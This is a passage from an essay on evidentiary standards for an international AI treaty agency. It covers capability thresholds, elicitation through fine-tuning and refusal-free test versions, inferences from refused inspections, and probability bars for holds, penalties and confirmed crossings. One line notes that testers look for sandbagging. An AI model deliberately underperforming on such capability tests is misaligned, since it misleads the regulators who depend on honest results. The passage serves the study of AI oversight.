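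Under a treaty, the agency also has to decide who is responsible for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses a cloud provider whose customer breaks the rules and a company that may or may not have government backing. A hold can avoid these questions because it applies to the model, but a sanction against a state requires answering them. However, a state's duty to prevent prohibited projects would be easier to enforce than a ban on directing them, as it was in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

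A charge that a model "can do X" is incomplete unless the threshold specifies how many attempts the model gets, how long each may last, which tools it may use, whether testers may train it further and how much human help it may receive. A sensible rule would allow whatever a foreseeable user could do after release. Raman and colleagues recommend giving testers versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests, adding software tools for cyber tests, and fine-tuning the model (training it further on specialised material). They consider fine-tuning especially important for models whose weights the developer will publish, because anyone can then fine-tune them.

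The same model could therefore cross the threshold if its developer published the weights, but not if it kept them private and controlled access. That seems acceptable if the rule is about danger to the public, but the developer would need a new assessment before changing how it releases the model.

Elicitation also improves with time. The commentary in the draft superintelligence agreement mentions that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. If that happens, the agency should be able to impose a new hold, but it should not penalise the developer for failing to use a method that nobody had yet discovered.

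A model may also be dangerous before it is finished. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" its Critical level. A forecast cannot support a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, but it can justify a pause during training, when stopping causes fairly little disruption and someone could already steal the model.

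### Agreed tests and refused access

A presumption could save a tribunal from revisiting the science in every case. If a model succeeded often enough in an agreed series of tests, the tribunal would presume that it had crossed the threshold. The developer could rebut this on the balance of probabilities, for example by showing that the solutions had leaked into the training data. Andrus Veerpalu's growth hormone case suggests that independent statisticians should review the tests before anyone relies on them, and that the developer should have access to the data behind them.

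A failed series of tests should not automatically create a presumption in the developer's favour, because a failure is much weaker evidence than a success. A failed series should count for the developer only to the extent that the testers met agreed standards of elicitation and looked for sandbagging.

The test also needs a rule for borderline scores. Raman and colleagues say developers can compare the threshold with either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval. In the hypothetical case, 22 successes in 49 attempts is a rate of 45 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 31 to 60. The model passes as safe if the agency uses the average, which is below the threshold of 50, but not if it uses the upper end. When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues would run more tests on a larger sample. An overlap is a good reason to begin or extend a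 hold, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

The draft superintelligence agreement contains a much stronger presumption. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The practical reason is that nobody can safely test whether a model can destroy humanity, whereas inspectors can estimate computing operations. But the provision mentions no way to rebut the assumption, so a company that exceeded the limit through carelessness would be presumed to have the same aim as one that was secretly building superintelligence. The draft also permits Protective Actions against activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence, so the assumption could form part of the case for an attack. Presuming a dangerous aim would be a reasonable basis for stopping the training run, but not for bombing the building.

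Refusing access should also have consequences. The website's treaty draft allows the agency to deny permission for a large training run if its staff do not get sufficient access to the data. For an existing model, the tribunal could draw an adverse inference from the refusal. Suppose the refusal rates are the same as in the earlier doping example, so that 60 per cent of developers with a prohibited model refuse and 20 per cent of the others do. A refusal would then raise the probability of a crossing from 5 to 14 per cent, which is enough for a hold but far too low for a penalty.

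Developers may have honest reasons to refuse an inspection, such as fear that inspectors will pass secrets to a competitor. If inspectors had to work on the developer's premises and could not copy anything, fewer honest developers would need to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. If the refusal rate among honest developers fell from 20 to 5 per cent, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 5 to 39 per cent.

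In a penalty case, an adverse inference could lead the tribunal to punish a developer largely for its silence. If the probability of a crossing was already 60 per cent, a refusal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it to 82 per cent. It would be better to make refusal a separate violation with its own penalty, as the EU does when a company breaks a seal. The tribunal could still use the refusal as evidence for a hold or a confirmed crossing.

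### Rivals, false precision and holds that never end

If the bar for holds is low, a company could delay a competitor's launch by accusing it, and a government could do the same to a rival state's leading laboratory. The best protection is to require evidence and give no weight to the accusation itself. If rivals would complain equally often about safe and prohibited models, a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability that the model is prohibited. Anyone who knowingly submits false evidence should also be penalized.

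Voting rules can help prevent malicious inspections, but a veto can also block inspections that would find a violation. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either can block an inspection of its own sites. The website's version needs only a majority of a 15-member council. Both versions limit these inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory.

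Cold War treaties avoided some of this difficulty because the two sides were in similar positions. AMC Insights (2026) attributes the strong verification in US-Soviet agreements to the two sides' equal incentives and equal ability to demand it. It finds weaker verification in multilateral treaties, even for equally dangerous weapons. If one country had a long lead in AI, the others would gain from almost any hold, and the leading country would have good reason to distrust a council in which the others had a majority. Technical staff should therefore decide on short holds, with a quick appeal to people who do not represent a competitor.

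Another objection is that the numbers are invented. Nobody can measure the probability of a crossing to two decimal places, and nobody has shown that a missed crossing is exactly nine times as bad as a wrongful halt. Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine important decisions and should only inform them. They consider tests of ability much less uncertain. Such tests help to estimate the probability of a crossing, but the nine-to-one ratio still depends on how likely the ability is to cause harm.

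The practical test is whether reasonable changes to the estimates of harm would change the decision. If a missed crossing is 4 to 19 times as harmful as a short halt, the bar for a hold lies between 0.20 and 0.05, and a model with a 0.6 probability of having crossed is well above it. If a wrongful penalty is two to five times as harmful as a missed one, the bar for a penalty lies between 0.67 and 0.83, and the same model falls below it. Only the finding of a confirmed crossing is sensitive to these estimates. If a lasting prohibition is twice as harmful as a missed crossing, the bar for that finding rises to 0.67 and the model no longer meets it.

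The treaty could put the standards in words, such as "a real possibility", "more likely than not" and "comfortable satisfaction", and give the percentages in guidance. Words alone would probably be too weak, since mock jurors responded to numerical standards but not to verbal ones. Whoever estimates the probability should be independent of the developer. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit uncertainty to produce the low estimates they want, and a bar of 0.10 would give a developer a strong incentive to produce an estimate of 0.09.

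People will also disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. A participant in *Reframing the burden of proof* compares drug approval, where excessive caution and excessive speed can both lead to deaths, with aviation, where the pressure on the regulator is mostly towards safety. Someone who expects AI to produce new medicines soon will consider delay more harmful than someone who expects a pandemic. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Even on their view, a regulator has to decide how likely it must be that a model poses such a risk before stopping it.

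The formula gives little guidance if the possible loss is extinction. If wrongly clearing a model is a million times worse than wrongly prohibiting it, a probability of about one in a million is enough for a finding against the model, and almost no evidence could show that a powerful model was below that level. Anyone who accepts that ratio should openly support a ban based on computing power, as the draft superintelligence agreement does, rather than a hearing on each model, which the developer could not win.

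For smaller but still severe harms, governments should settle the ratio before a particular model is in dispute. The main reason, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that companies have a strong incentive to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. They add that companies already make these value judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

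Finally, temporary holds may become permanent. The website's draft lets the agency pause a training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" until the agency considers it safe to continue, with no deadline. Officials may be blamed for a disaster if they lift a hold too early but will seldom be criticized for extending one, so the agency could end up prohibiting models on a 10 per cent suspicion.

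The draft already contains a better approach. Its director-general can change a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A hold could lapse the same way. To renew it, the agency should have to name the tests it still plans to run and how long they will take.

The probability of a crossing required to extend a hold should also rise with the length of the extension. If each month of a hold does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 9, a further nine months would do 9 units of harm and require a probability of 0.5, the same as for confirming a crossing. Time during which a developer withholds access should not count toward the hold, because the developer could otherwise wait for it to expire. When no useful test remains, the agency should have to either confirm the crossing or lift the hold, with whatever safeguards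 the remaining doubt justifies.
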